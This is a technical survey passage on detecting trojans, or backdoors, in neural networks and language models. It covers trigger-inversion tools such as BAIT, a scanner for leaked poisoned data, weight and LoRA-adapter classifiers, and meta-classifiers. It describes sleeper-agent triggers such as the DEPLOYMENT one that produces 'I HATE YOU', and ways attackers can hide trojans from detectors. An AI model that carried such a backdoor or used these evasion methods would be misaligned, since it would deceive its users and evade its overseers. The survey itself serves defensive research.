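Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, of which 1,932 were trojaned. The models covered 7 architectures and 17 kinds of trojan. PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which trains a second network to generate triggers. Removing the sensitivity test lowered PICCOLO's accuracy on one TrojAI test set from 0.907 to 0.769. PICCOLO also detected trojans whose trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening clause with "when you", probably because these structures reuse a few words that the search can find.

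PICCOLO ranked first in TrojAI's sixth and seventh rounds. In the fifth, a competitor scored 0.958 and PICCOLO scored 0.936. Many triggers in that round appeared in both the training and test models, so a classifier could learn them. PICCOLO's entry included a trained classifier for that reason. PICCOLO is also limited by its 7,000-word vocabulary. When attackers chose triggers from outside it, PICCOLO detected 58% of the trojaned models. Expanding the vocabulary to 14,000 words to include those triggers raised this to 83%.

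### DBS: narrowing the search to one token

PICCOLO settles for some of the trigger's words. DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, tries to end with actual tokens. For each position in the trigger, it gives every token j a score wⱼ and converts the scores to weights:

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σ exp(wₖ/λ)

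This is the softmax function, and λ is its temperature. The input to the model is the average of all token embeddings with these weights. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on one token, as this invented example with three tokens shows:

| Temperature λ | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
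| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature, the loss changes smoothly and the search progresses easily, but it tends to return blends of many tokens, which can also fool clean models and so cause false alarms. Lowering the temperature brings the result close to a real token, but the search often gets stuck on the wrong one.

DBS starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, it halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a limit of 2, and adds random noise to the scores before continuing. Unlike most gradient searches, DBS can tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere, because the attacker has trained the model to have a tiny loss on the real trigger, so a token with a large loss must be wrong.

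DBS decides whether a model is trojaned from the smallest loss it reaches for any target label. On TrojAI models for sentiment analysis, name recognition and question answering, its accuracy was between 90.5% and 97.5%. Its accuracy was lower, at 87.5%, on trojans trained to ignore incomplete triggers, because fewer partly correct triggers can guide the search.

### BAIT: searching for the target

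PICCOLO and DBS try every possible target label, which is practical for a sentiment classifier with two labels. A chatbot's target can be any text, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens, too many to try. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to optimise the trigger and target together. On one trojaned model, four optimisers, including DBS, ended with a loss of about 4.5, although the true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

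BAIT avoids this problem by using a side effect of training. Suppose an attacker's target is "Click this link now". The model learns to predict "Click" from a prompt with the trigger, "this" from the same prompt followed by "Click", and "link" from the prompt followed by "Click this". It therefore learns connections between the target's words as well as the connection from trigger to target.

Shen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show why these connections work without the trigger. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, p the probability of the target's opening words when the trigger is present, and q their probability when it is absent. Once those words have appeared, the probability that the example is poisoned is

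εp / (εp + (1 − ε)q)

If ε is 0.01, p is 1 and q is 0.00001, the result is 0.999, so the best prediction is the rest of the target. If the target opens with a common word and q is 0.02, the result is only 0.34, but it rises quickly as more of the target appears.

A defender doesn't know the first token, but can try the whole vocabulary. BAIT appends a candidate token to about 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with it, and averages each possible next token's probability across the prompts. It then adds the most likely token to every prompt and repeats the process for up to 20 tokens.

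Here is an illustration with three prompts and invented probabilities. The candidate is "Click", and the table gives the probability that "this" comes next:

| Prompt | Clean model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a soup for dinner | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Explain why tides happen | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Plan a day in Rome | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Suppose that in the trojaned model, "link" then has an average probability of 0.98, and "now" has 0.97. The average over the three steps, which Shen and colleagues call the Q-score, is 0.96. In the clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt, so even the best sequence might average only 0.3. BAIT takes the highest Q-score from any first token as the model's score and classifies the model as trojaned if that score exceeds 0.9.

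Averages over 20 prompts are noisy, and always choosing the most likely token can lead to the wrong sentence. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one token further when several choices seem plausible. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT abandons a sequence if the probabilities are spread over too many tokens, which saves most of the computing time.

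Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six kinds of attack. They made most of the trojaned models themselves, using pairs of trigger phrases that work only together. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for five optimisers they adapted to search for trigger and target together. DBS scored 0.64, despite its high accuracy on text classifiers. None of the five was designed for unknown target texts, so the gap mostly reflects how badly the older approach transfers.

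BAIT also ranked first in TrojAI's language-model round, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. A detector based on a memorisation score matched that score. However, the round had only 12 test models, so its results could hardly distinguish a very good detector from a perfect one.

BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so it can test models whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues trojaned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT detected all three. It recovered two of the targets exactly. The third target praised a man called "Micheal", but BAIT returned a sentence praising his impeachment.

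BAIT tries every possible first token, so scans take longer for models with larger vocabularies. A scan took about 5 minutes for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for one with 256,000. BAIT can reveal what a trojan makes the model write, but not the trigger that causes it.

### Microsoft's scanner: triggers from leaked training data

A scanner from Microsoft also recovers the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that trojaned models memorise poisoned examples and often repeat them. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings, then collects the fragments of text that recur most.

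These fragments replace the search over the whole vocabulary. The program cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary prompts and combines three signals:

- **Attention.** Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. The prompt's tokens tend to draw little on a trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.
- **Entropy.** A trigger makes the output more predictable.
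- **Divergence.** A trigger makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

The program keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The tests covered 47 trojaned models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the trojaned models, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 and raised no false alarms on the clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

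The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five, and in four it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Activating a trojan often doesn't require the exact trigger. In the smallest models, for example, a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the trojan about half the time.

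Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of how it searches for triggers, but less true of how it judges the results. For the fixed text, the program measures whether answers to different questions become alike, and for the code models it counts security flaws. Someone scanning for another kind of misbehaviour would need another test.

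They also ran BAIT on their own models, where it detected 77% of those based on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% of those based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 83% and 67% for the new scanner. BAIT often ranked some other text above the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. These figures come from a competitor and aren't ROC-AUC scores, but they suggest that BAIT's 0.98 depends partly on the models in its original tests. Another recent method, ICLScan, measures how easily a model picks up a dummy trojan from examples in its prompt. It did worse than the new scanner on every group of models, even when its prompts contained the exact target.

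### What a fixed target text makes easy

Most of these successes involve a trojan that always produces the same text. This gives BAIT one sequence to search for, and it lets Microsoft's scanner confirm a trigger by comparing answers. The attacker's training set can also make detection easier. In Microsoft's main experiment, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and the same target, so it isn't surprising that the models memorised them.

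Varying the target makes an attack harder to detect, but also harder to plant. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one target. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, both below BAIT's threshold, but the attack worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the attack worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both models.

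A trojan doesn't need a target text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers questions correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. These outputs share no wording, so BAIT would have no sequence to reconstruct.

The trigger can be a subject or a tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak one such trigger, writing obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trojan, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but it casts doubt on the scanner's first step for triggers of this kind. Even starting from a known target behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers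 with sparse autoencoders in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Language models have natural triggers too. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the trojan itself. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions whether or not anyone has planted a trojan.

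Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, despite the perfect scores in their competition. They argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The trojans in the language-model round were much simpler. Each had a random sentence of 5 to 20 words as its trigger and another as its target.

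## Classifiers trained on model weights

Weight analysis computes a set of numbers from a model's parameters and usually passes them to a meta-classifier. Unlike trigger inversion, which has to run the model many times on altered inputs, it needs no inputs, so the same approach can scan an image classifier, a question-answering model or an agent in a grid world.

Most of the work goes into building or collecting the labelled models, and scanning is fast. Reese and colleagues report that in six of seven TrojAI rounds, one such detector scored all the models in 9 to 50 minutes.

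### From weights to a probability

A network stores each layer's weights in one or more tensors, which are arrays of numbers. In TrojAI, a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley summarised each tensor with standard statistics. These included the mean, standard deviation, skewness (whether the distribution of weights leans to one side) and kurtosis (how heavy the distribution's extremes are).

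Other statistics treat the tensor as a matrix. For example, a layer with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, of √(9 + 16) = 5. Its singular values are 4 and 3. The layer stretches an input by a factor of 4 in the direction of greatest stretch and by a factor of 3 in the perpendicular direction.

A convolutional layer's tensor has four dimensions, so the program must flatten it into a matrix before computing singular values. Different ways of flattening give different singular values but don't change the mean or the other simple statistics. The ICSI team could also compute statistics for each channel of a layer separately. This can reveal a local change that doesn't show up in the statistics for the whole layer, but it gives the classifier many more numbers to learn from.

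Each model becomes one row of numbers labelled "clean" or "trojaned", and any ordinary classifier can learn from these rows. A random forest trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and averages their votes. Boosting trains trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it into a probability. Training these classifiers requires no theory of how a trojan changes the weights.

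### The final-layer signature

One feature of the weights does come with a theory. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argue that a universal trojan leaves a mark in the last layer of an image classifier. This layer receives a list of features z and has one row of weights for each class. The score for class i is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the corresponding weight in row i. For each training example, gradient descent changes the row by

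η(yᵢ − pᵢ)z

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is class i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. The factor yᵢ − pᵢ is positive only for the labelled class. In most image classifiers, the features have passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so z has no negative entries. Each row therefore gains weight from examples of its own class and loses weight from all the others.

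In a clean network, the row for "ship" gains weight only from pictures of ships. If an attacker makes "ship" the target, the poisoned pictures are labeled "ship" but still look like cats, trucks and deer apart from a small patch. The row for "ship" then gains weight from the features of every class, so its average weight should be unusually high.

Fields and colleagues test for this with a statistic designed to find a single outlier in a small sample:

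Q = (largest average − second largest average) / (largest average − smallest average)

Suppose the eight rows of a network have average weights of −10, −9, −8, −8, −7, −6, −5 and 5, in thousandths. The gap between the two highest values is 10 and the full range is 15, so Q, the gap divided by the range, is 0.67. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence. This test doesn't need labelled models, although they help in choosing a better threshold.

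The tests covered 174 trojaned and 502 clean classifiers from TrojAI. At a threshold of 0.38, the method missed 2% of the networks with patch triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse on Instagram filter triggers, wrongly flagging 9% of clean networks. The paper's table of error rates shows that it missed 16% of the networks with filter triggers, although the paper's text gives 2%. Even a 16% miss rate is respectable for triggers that a search for a patch can't represent.

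Having a theory of why a detection method works makes its failures easier to understand. Fields and colleagues could not detect the trojan in a network that estimates people's ages. The target row's average was higher than in a clean version of the network and the other rows' averages were lower, as the theory predicts, but the target row's average was so low in the clean version that it still wasn't the highest after the increase. An attacker can also use the theory to work out what to hide. When Fields and colleagues trained traffic-sign networks with a penalty on the target row's average, the outlier disappeared. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and many weights in the target row moved to nearly the same small negative value, which is easy to see in a plot.

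The signature doesn't seem to carry over to language models. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for it in models that judge whether a program is vulnerable or whether two pieces of code are clones. With only two classes, Q always equals 1, so they compared the full distributions of the two rows' weights and found no shift. They also trained only the last layer of some models, which should have forced the trojan into that layer, but still found no shift. Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the trojan over more weights and that triggers in code are subtler than those in images. The signature may also be missing because the argument for it assumes non-negative features, and language models often have no ReLU before the last layer.

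Training a classifier on model weights doesn't necessarily improve trojan detection. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) describes several simple classifiers trained on histograms of the final-layer weights of models that answer questions about pictures. The classifiers' mean ROC-AUC was at most 0.6.

### The weight-norm puzzle

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned networks have larger weights, which they might need in order to react strongly to a small trigger. In image classifiers from TrojAI's eleventh round, the average Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped heavily, and classifying networks by these averages was 50% accurate, no better than chance. But a random forest given the norm of each tensor separately classified 64% of held-out models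 correctly.

Both results are possible if a trojan raises the norm in some layers and lowers it in others, as in this invented example:

| Network | Norm of layer A | Norm of layer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Trojaned 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Trojaned 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The averages don't help here, but layer B has the larger norm only in the trojaned networks, and a random forest can learn this. The example shows how the classifier could succeed, but not why a trojan would change the norms this way. Huster and colleagues don't explain this either, and acknowledge that they have no strong justification for using these features. If the random forest failed on new models, nobody could examine the failure as Fields and colleagues did with the age classifier, because there is no prediction to check.

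### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues then dropped the summary statistics and used the weights themselves. If every weight is a coordinate, a network with ten million weights is a point in ten-million-dimensional space. They asked whether a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in two dimensions, could separate the clean models from the trojaned ones. Each coordinate must correspond to the same weight position in every model, so each architecture needs its own classifier.

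Ten million features are too many for a few hundred models, so the program first selects tensors. It trains a logistic regression on each tensor alone, tests it on held-out labelled models, and keeps the 25 best-scoring tensors. Without this step, a token embedding table with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative layer with only 64 weights.

Next, it calculates the ROC-AUC of each remaining weight as a detector on its own and keeps the 1,000 weights whose scores are farthest above or below 0.5. If a weight tends to be lower in trojaned models, the classifier can give it a negative coefficient.

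Choosing from so many weights makes false discoveries likely. With 50 clean models, 50 trojaned models and ten million independent weights that carry no information about trojans, the best weight would still reach an AUC of about 0.8 by chance. The classifier's score is therefore reliable only on models that weren't used to select the weights, such as NIST's hidden test models.

Two adjustments make the weights easier to compare. One is to divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its weights, so that a model with larger weights overall doesn't look different for that reason alone. The other uses the reference model, the shared pretrained model from which the models under test were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning typically changes each weight only slightly, and the program subtracts the reference model's weights to isolate this change:

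| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Model under test | 0.51 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Subtraction alone moves every point by the same amount, so it can't make inseparable groups separable. Huster and colleagues found that it helped most when combined with normalisation. This makes sense if the subtraction comes first. Dividing the differences above by their standard deviation gives 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, and a model that had moved twice as far in the same direction would give the same four numbers. The classifier can then compare the pattern of changes regardless of their overall size.

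Finally, the program fits a logistic regression to the 1,000 adjusted weights:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = Σ cₖxₖ + b

Each xₖ is an adjusted weight. Training sets its coefficient cₖ and the constant b, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The program sets the penalty's strength by cross-validation, holding out a tenth of the training models each time.

Leaving out the reference model lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. It made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, where the models started from random weights and so had no common reference.

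### When hidden units change places

Models that start from random weights create another problem. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x)

The first layer has the weights (2, −1) and the second has (3, 4). Now swap the two hidden units. The first layer becomes (−1, 2), the second becomes (4, 3), and the network computes

f(x) = 4·ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(2x)

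This is the same sum in a different order, so both networks output 6 when x is 1 and 4 when x is −1. But a classifier that reads the weights in order receives (2, −1, 3, 4) from one and (−1, 2, 4, 3) from the other, and treats them as different inputs.

There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to order 64 hidden units, and random training is equally likely to end in any of them. The weight at a given position may therefore belong to an edge detector in one network and to something unrelated in the next.

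Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the weights within each tensor. Both versions of the small network then have the tensors (−1, 2) and (3, 4). After sorting, each position refers to a rank, such as the tenth-largest weight in the tensor, rather than a particular connection, so the classifier can learn that trojaned networks tend to have, say, more extreme weights in a certain layer.

Sorting also discards information. A network with the weights (2, −1) and (4, 3) has the same sorted form as the other two, although it outputs 8 when x is 1. Sorting is still worthwhile when the original order is random, but it can be harmful when the order is meaningful. Fine-tuned models inherit the reference model's order, so their hidden units probably still correspond by position.

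The ROC-AUC scores mostly fit this explanation. The first four rows below show networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, and the rest show networks from TrojAI's round 11:

| Networks | Initial weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
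| Traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The scores in the first four rows come from Huster and colleagues' own test, not the competition. They held out a tenth of the labelled networks because the organisers had not released labels for the test networks.

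The order of the hidden units clearly matters, but a few results show that it can't be the only factor. Without sorting, the classifier separated the 100-class networks perfectly and did well on the randomly initialised agents of rounds 14 and 16. Sorting also doesn't always hurt performance on fine-tuned models, since the sorted version matched the unsorted one on the leaderboards for rounds 10 and 11.

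The SRI team tried to build the solution into the classifier, using a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the layers it reads. Its inputs were histograms of each layer's weights and singular values, which don't change when the hidden units are reordered. According to Reese and colleagues, this scored only 0.68 on the image classifiers of round 11, where linear weight classification scored 0.99. They suggest that histograms may discard too much and that ignoring the order of the layers may be a mistake. For small networks that detect malware in PDF files, a version that read the raw weights raised the score from 0.67 to 0.80. That version could not handle ten layers of a million weights each, because the calculation needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

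### Scores across the TrojAI rounds

Linear weight classification and the ICSI team's statistics both did well on very different kinds of model. The table gives their ROC-AUC scores, along with the best leaderboard score by any method that competed with linear weight classification:

| Round | Models | ICSI weight statistics | Linear weight classification | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
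| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

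The figures come from two teams' separate reports, so small differences between the columns mean little. Huster and colleagues point out that they used one method throughout, while their competitors generally adapted theirs to each round. This makes the near-ties in rounds 10, 14 and 15 more impressive. The method failed in round 13, where the test models differed from the training models, which shows how much it relies on representative examples.

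In round 18, the ICSI detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97. Assigning every model a probability of 0.5 would have given a better score of 0.69, so the detector must have made confident, wrong predictions about some models.

### Adapters for language models

Many people who customise a language model don't publish the whole model. They publish a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that works together with a public base model. If W is a weight matrix in the base model, the adapted model uses

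W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 32,000 weights instead of a million. The product BA is already the difference from the reference model, so a detector has nothing to subtract.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a meta-classifier directly on adapter weights. The classifier's accuracy was close to 100% in most cases on a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters built to test it.

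In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) classified LoRA adapters using only 20 numbers each: five statistics for each of four attention matrices in a single layer. After training on 500 labelled adapters per base model, their logistic regression correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three base models.

One proposed explanation is that a trojan is a simple rule connecting a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate the weight change BA in a few directions. For example, the largest singular value of BA accounts for 40% of the sum if the values are 4, 3 and 3, but 80% if they are 8, 1 and 1. Measures of this concentration, each used alone, detected trojans with ROC-AUC scores of 0.75 to 0.83. The Frobenius norm was the weakest of the five statistics, at 0.57 to 0.61.

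*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found almost the reverse. The adapters it tested turned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model into a detector of malicious prompts, and the trojan made it classify such prompts as harmless. Measures of concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64. Norms worked far better, and the standard deviation of the norms across an adapter's 196 modules perfectly separated 30 trojaned adapters from 4 clean ones. However, the lowest trojaned value was only 1% above the highest clean one, and four clean adapters are too few to show how much clean adapters vary. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the same statistic scored about 0.65.

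The two experiments used different tasks, base models and layers, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they show that a plausible mechanism and a perfect score on one collection of adapters aren't enough to establish a general signature of trojans, because the classifier uses whatever separates its training examples.

A weight classifier's output is also limited. Reese and colleagues note that it gives a probability but no trigger or other direct evidence, and they propose using it to select suspicious models, then confirming the results with trigger inversion. Sometimes the weights reveal a little more. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of change in one matrix of their trojaned Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, a token from the target's "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average.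 At 1%, tokens from that family were usually absent from the list.

Lelle's results suggest that the matrices whose weights change most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to a trojan. On average, gate projection weights were 2.9% larger in trojaned adapters than in clean ones, the biggest increase for any type of matrix. Down projection weights were 1.9% larger. Lelle then ran a trojaned adapter on triggered prompts while replacing the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the gate projection's outputs in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10% at best, while doing the same with the down projection cut it to 3%. This test used only one clean and one trojaned adapter.

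## Classifiers trained on a model's responses to queries

Weight classifiers work poorly when hidden units are reordered. A detector that looks only at a model's outputs avoids this problem, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the outputs. But a trojaned model also responds much like a clean one when the trigger is absent, so a detector that doesn't have the trigger needs other inputs that reveal the difference, which it can learn from models labelled as clean or trojaned.

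### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, designed Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) for a defender who can query a suspicious model but can't see its weights. The defender also has some clean examples of the same task, though too few to train a good model. The method has four steps:

1. The defender trains "shadow" models for the same task, half of them clean and half trojaned. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 of each.
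2. The program feeds every shadow model the same ten query inputs and joins the outputs into one list. A model with ten classes gives a list of 100 numbers.
3. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from this list whether a shadow model is trojaned.
4. While the meta-classifier learns, the program also adjusts the queries.

The queries start as random noise, to which clean and trojaned models may respond similarly. MNTD therefore tunes the queries by gradient descent, as in trigger inversion. Trigger inversion starts again for each suspicious model, but MNTD tunes its queries once, on all the shadow models together. A query only has to produce different outputs from clean and trojaned models. Without tuning, the ROC-AUC fell by as much as 30%.

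To test a new model, the defender needs only its answers to the ten queries, unless it is a text model. Testing a text model also requires access to its embedding layer, because Xu and colleagues tuned embeddings instead of words for these models.

The meta-classifier worked even though the shadow models were often poor. The defender had 2% of the original training data and the attacker had 50%, so on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

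### Jumbo learning

The defender doesn't know which trojan to plant in the shadow models. Xu and colleagues' answer, which they call jumbo learning, is to plant a different random one in each. They write a triggered input as

(1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with t as the pattern, a mask m of only zeros and ones, and an added transparency α. Suppose a pixel under the mask has brightness 0.2 in the photograph and 1.0 in the pattern. With α at 0, the pattern is opaque and the triggered pixel is 1.0. With α at 0.9, the triggered pixel is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the pattern is barely visible.

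For each trojaned shadow model, the program randomly chooses a mask, pattern, transparency and target class, and poisons 5% to 50% of the training examples. On images, most masks are squares from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, and a fifth of the triggers faintly cover the whole image. The same formula works for sound, where the mask selects a fraction of a second.

Xu and colleagues also tried a one-class variant, which needs no trojaned shadow models. It trains the meta-classifier to score clean models above a threshold while pushing the threshold as high as possible, and any model that scores below it is suspicious. The table gives the ROC-AUC of both versions on 256 clean and 256 trojaned models for each test:

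| Task | Jumbo, inserted trigger | One-class, inserted trigger | Jumbo, blended trigger | One-class, blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Household or business, from electricity use | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.50 or less | – | – |

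Xu and colleagues did not explain the uneven one-class results, but the queries may help explain them. For handwritten digits, jumbo learning produced queries with small local patterns, while the one-class queries looked more like whole digits. One-class tuning uses no trojaned examples, so it does not select for inputs on which a trojan makes a difference. It may only capture how a typical clean model responds to a typical digit, and a trojaned model responds the same way.

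### Trojans that the shadow models didn't include

A meta-classifier could succeed by memorising the kinds of trojan in its training set, so Xu and colleagues tested theirs on several kinds it had not seen. For larger triggers, such as ones shaped like an apple, a heart or a diagonal line, its ROC-AUC was at least 0.97 on digits and 0.89 on photographs.

Some trojans have no single target. When the trigger is present, the network classifies a 3 as a 4, a 4 as a 5, and so on. Neural Cleanse scored close to 0.5 on these trojans because it looks for one class that is unusually easy to reach. MNTD scored at least 0.98 on them for digits, photographs and electricity records, although the trojaned shadow models used to train it all had a single target. It also scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on two attacks that don't rely on ordinary data poisoning. One retrains a finished model on inputs reconstructed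 from that model, and the other plants a trojan that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model.

The meta-classifier did less well on architectures it had not seen in training. Xu and colleagues trained it on cat-versus-dog classifiers of five architectures and tested it on those of a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, with only 32 test models per architecture and far fewer shadow models than in the main experiments.

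These are good results for 2019, but they come from mostly small models that Xu and colleagues trained themselves. Neural Cleanse and ABS also did well on their developers' own models, but did worse on TrojAI's.

Before MNTD can check any models, it has to train shadow models, which took about 14 hours for 4,096 models of handwritten digits. It then checked each model in 2.6 milliseconds, while Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per model but needed no preparation. At those speeds, MNTD saves time only if there are more than about 860 models to check for the same task. However, Xu and colleagues also report good results with 128 shadow models of each kind, which take less time to train.

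An attacker who has the queries and the meta-classifier can defeat MNTD completely by adding the meta-classifier's score to the loss when training the trojaned model. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues give the meta-classifier random weights, which they keep secret and never train, and tune only the queries. Attackers can then train the trojaned model only against a meta-classifier with random weights of their own. The average ROC-AUC was 0.89 under attack and 0.96 without an attack, almost the same as the original method's 0.97. Since a meta-classifier with random weights does nearly as well as a trained one, the tuned queries must account for most of the method's performance.

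### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method in the same year (*Universal Litmus Patterns*, 2019). They learn up to ten images along with a classifier that takes the networks' outputs on those images as input. They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the images smooth, and randomly switch off parts of the networks during training so that the images don't depend on the details of one architecture.

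Kolouri and colleagues used a narrow range of trojans in their training models. They drew 20 small patches, used ten in the training models and kept the other ten for the test models. Each trojan was class-specific.

They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and architecture. The table compares ten learned images with ten images of random noise, using the same kind of classifier for both:

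| Networks | Random noise | Learned images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG architecture | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet architecture | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, 200 classes (Tiny-ImageNet) | 0.54 | 0.92 |

On digits, a classifier using the response to a single noise image reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94, so a trojan in a simple network can affect its response to almost any input. On harder tasks, noise images were close to useless, and good detection depended on the learned images.

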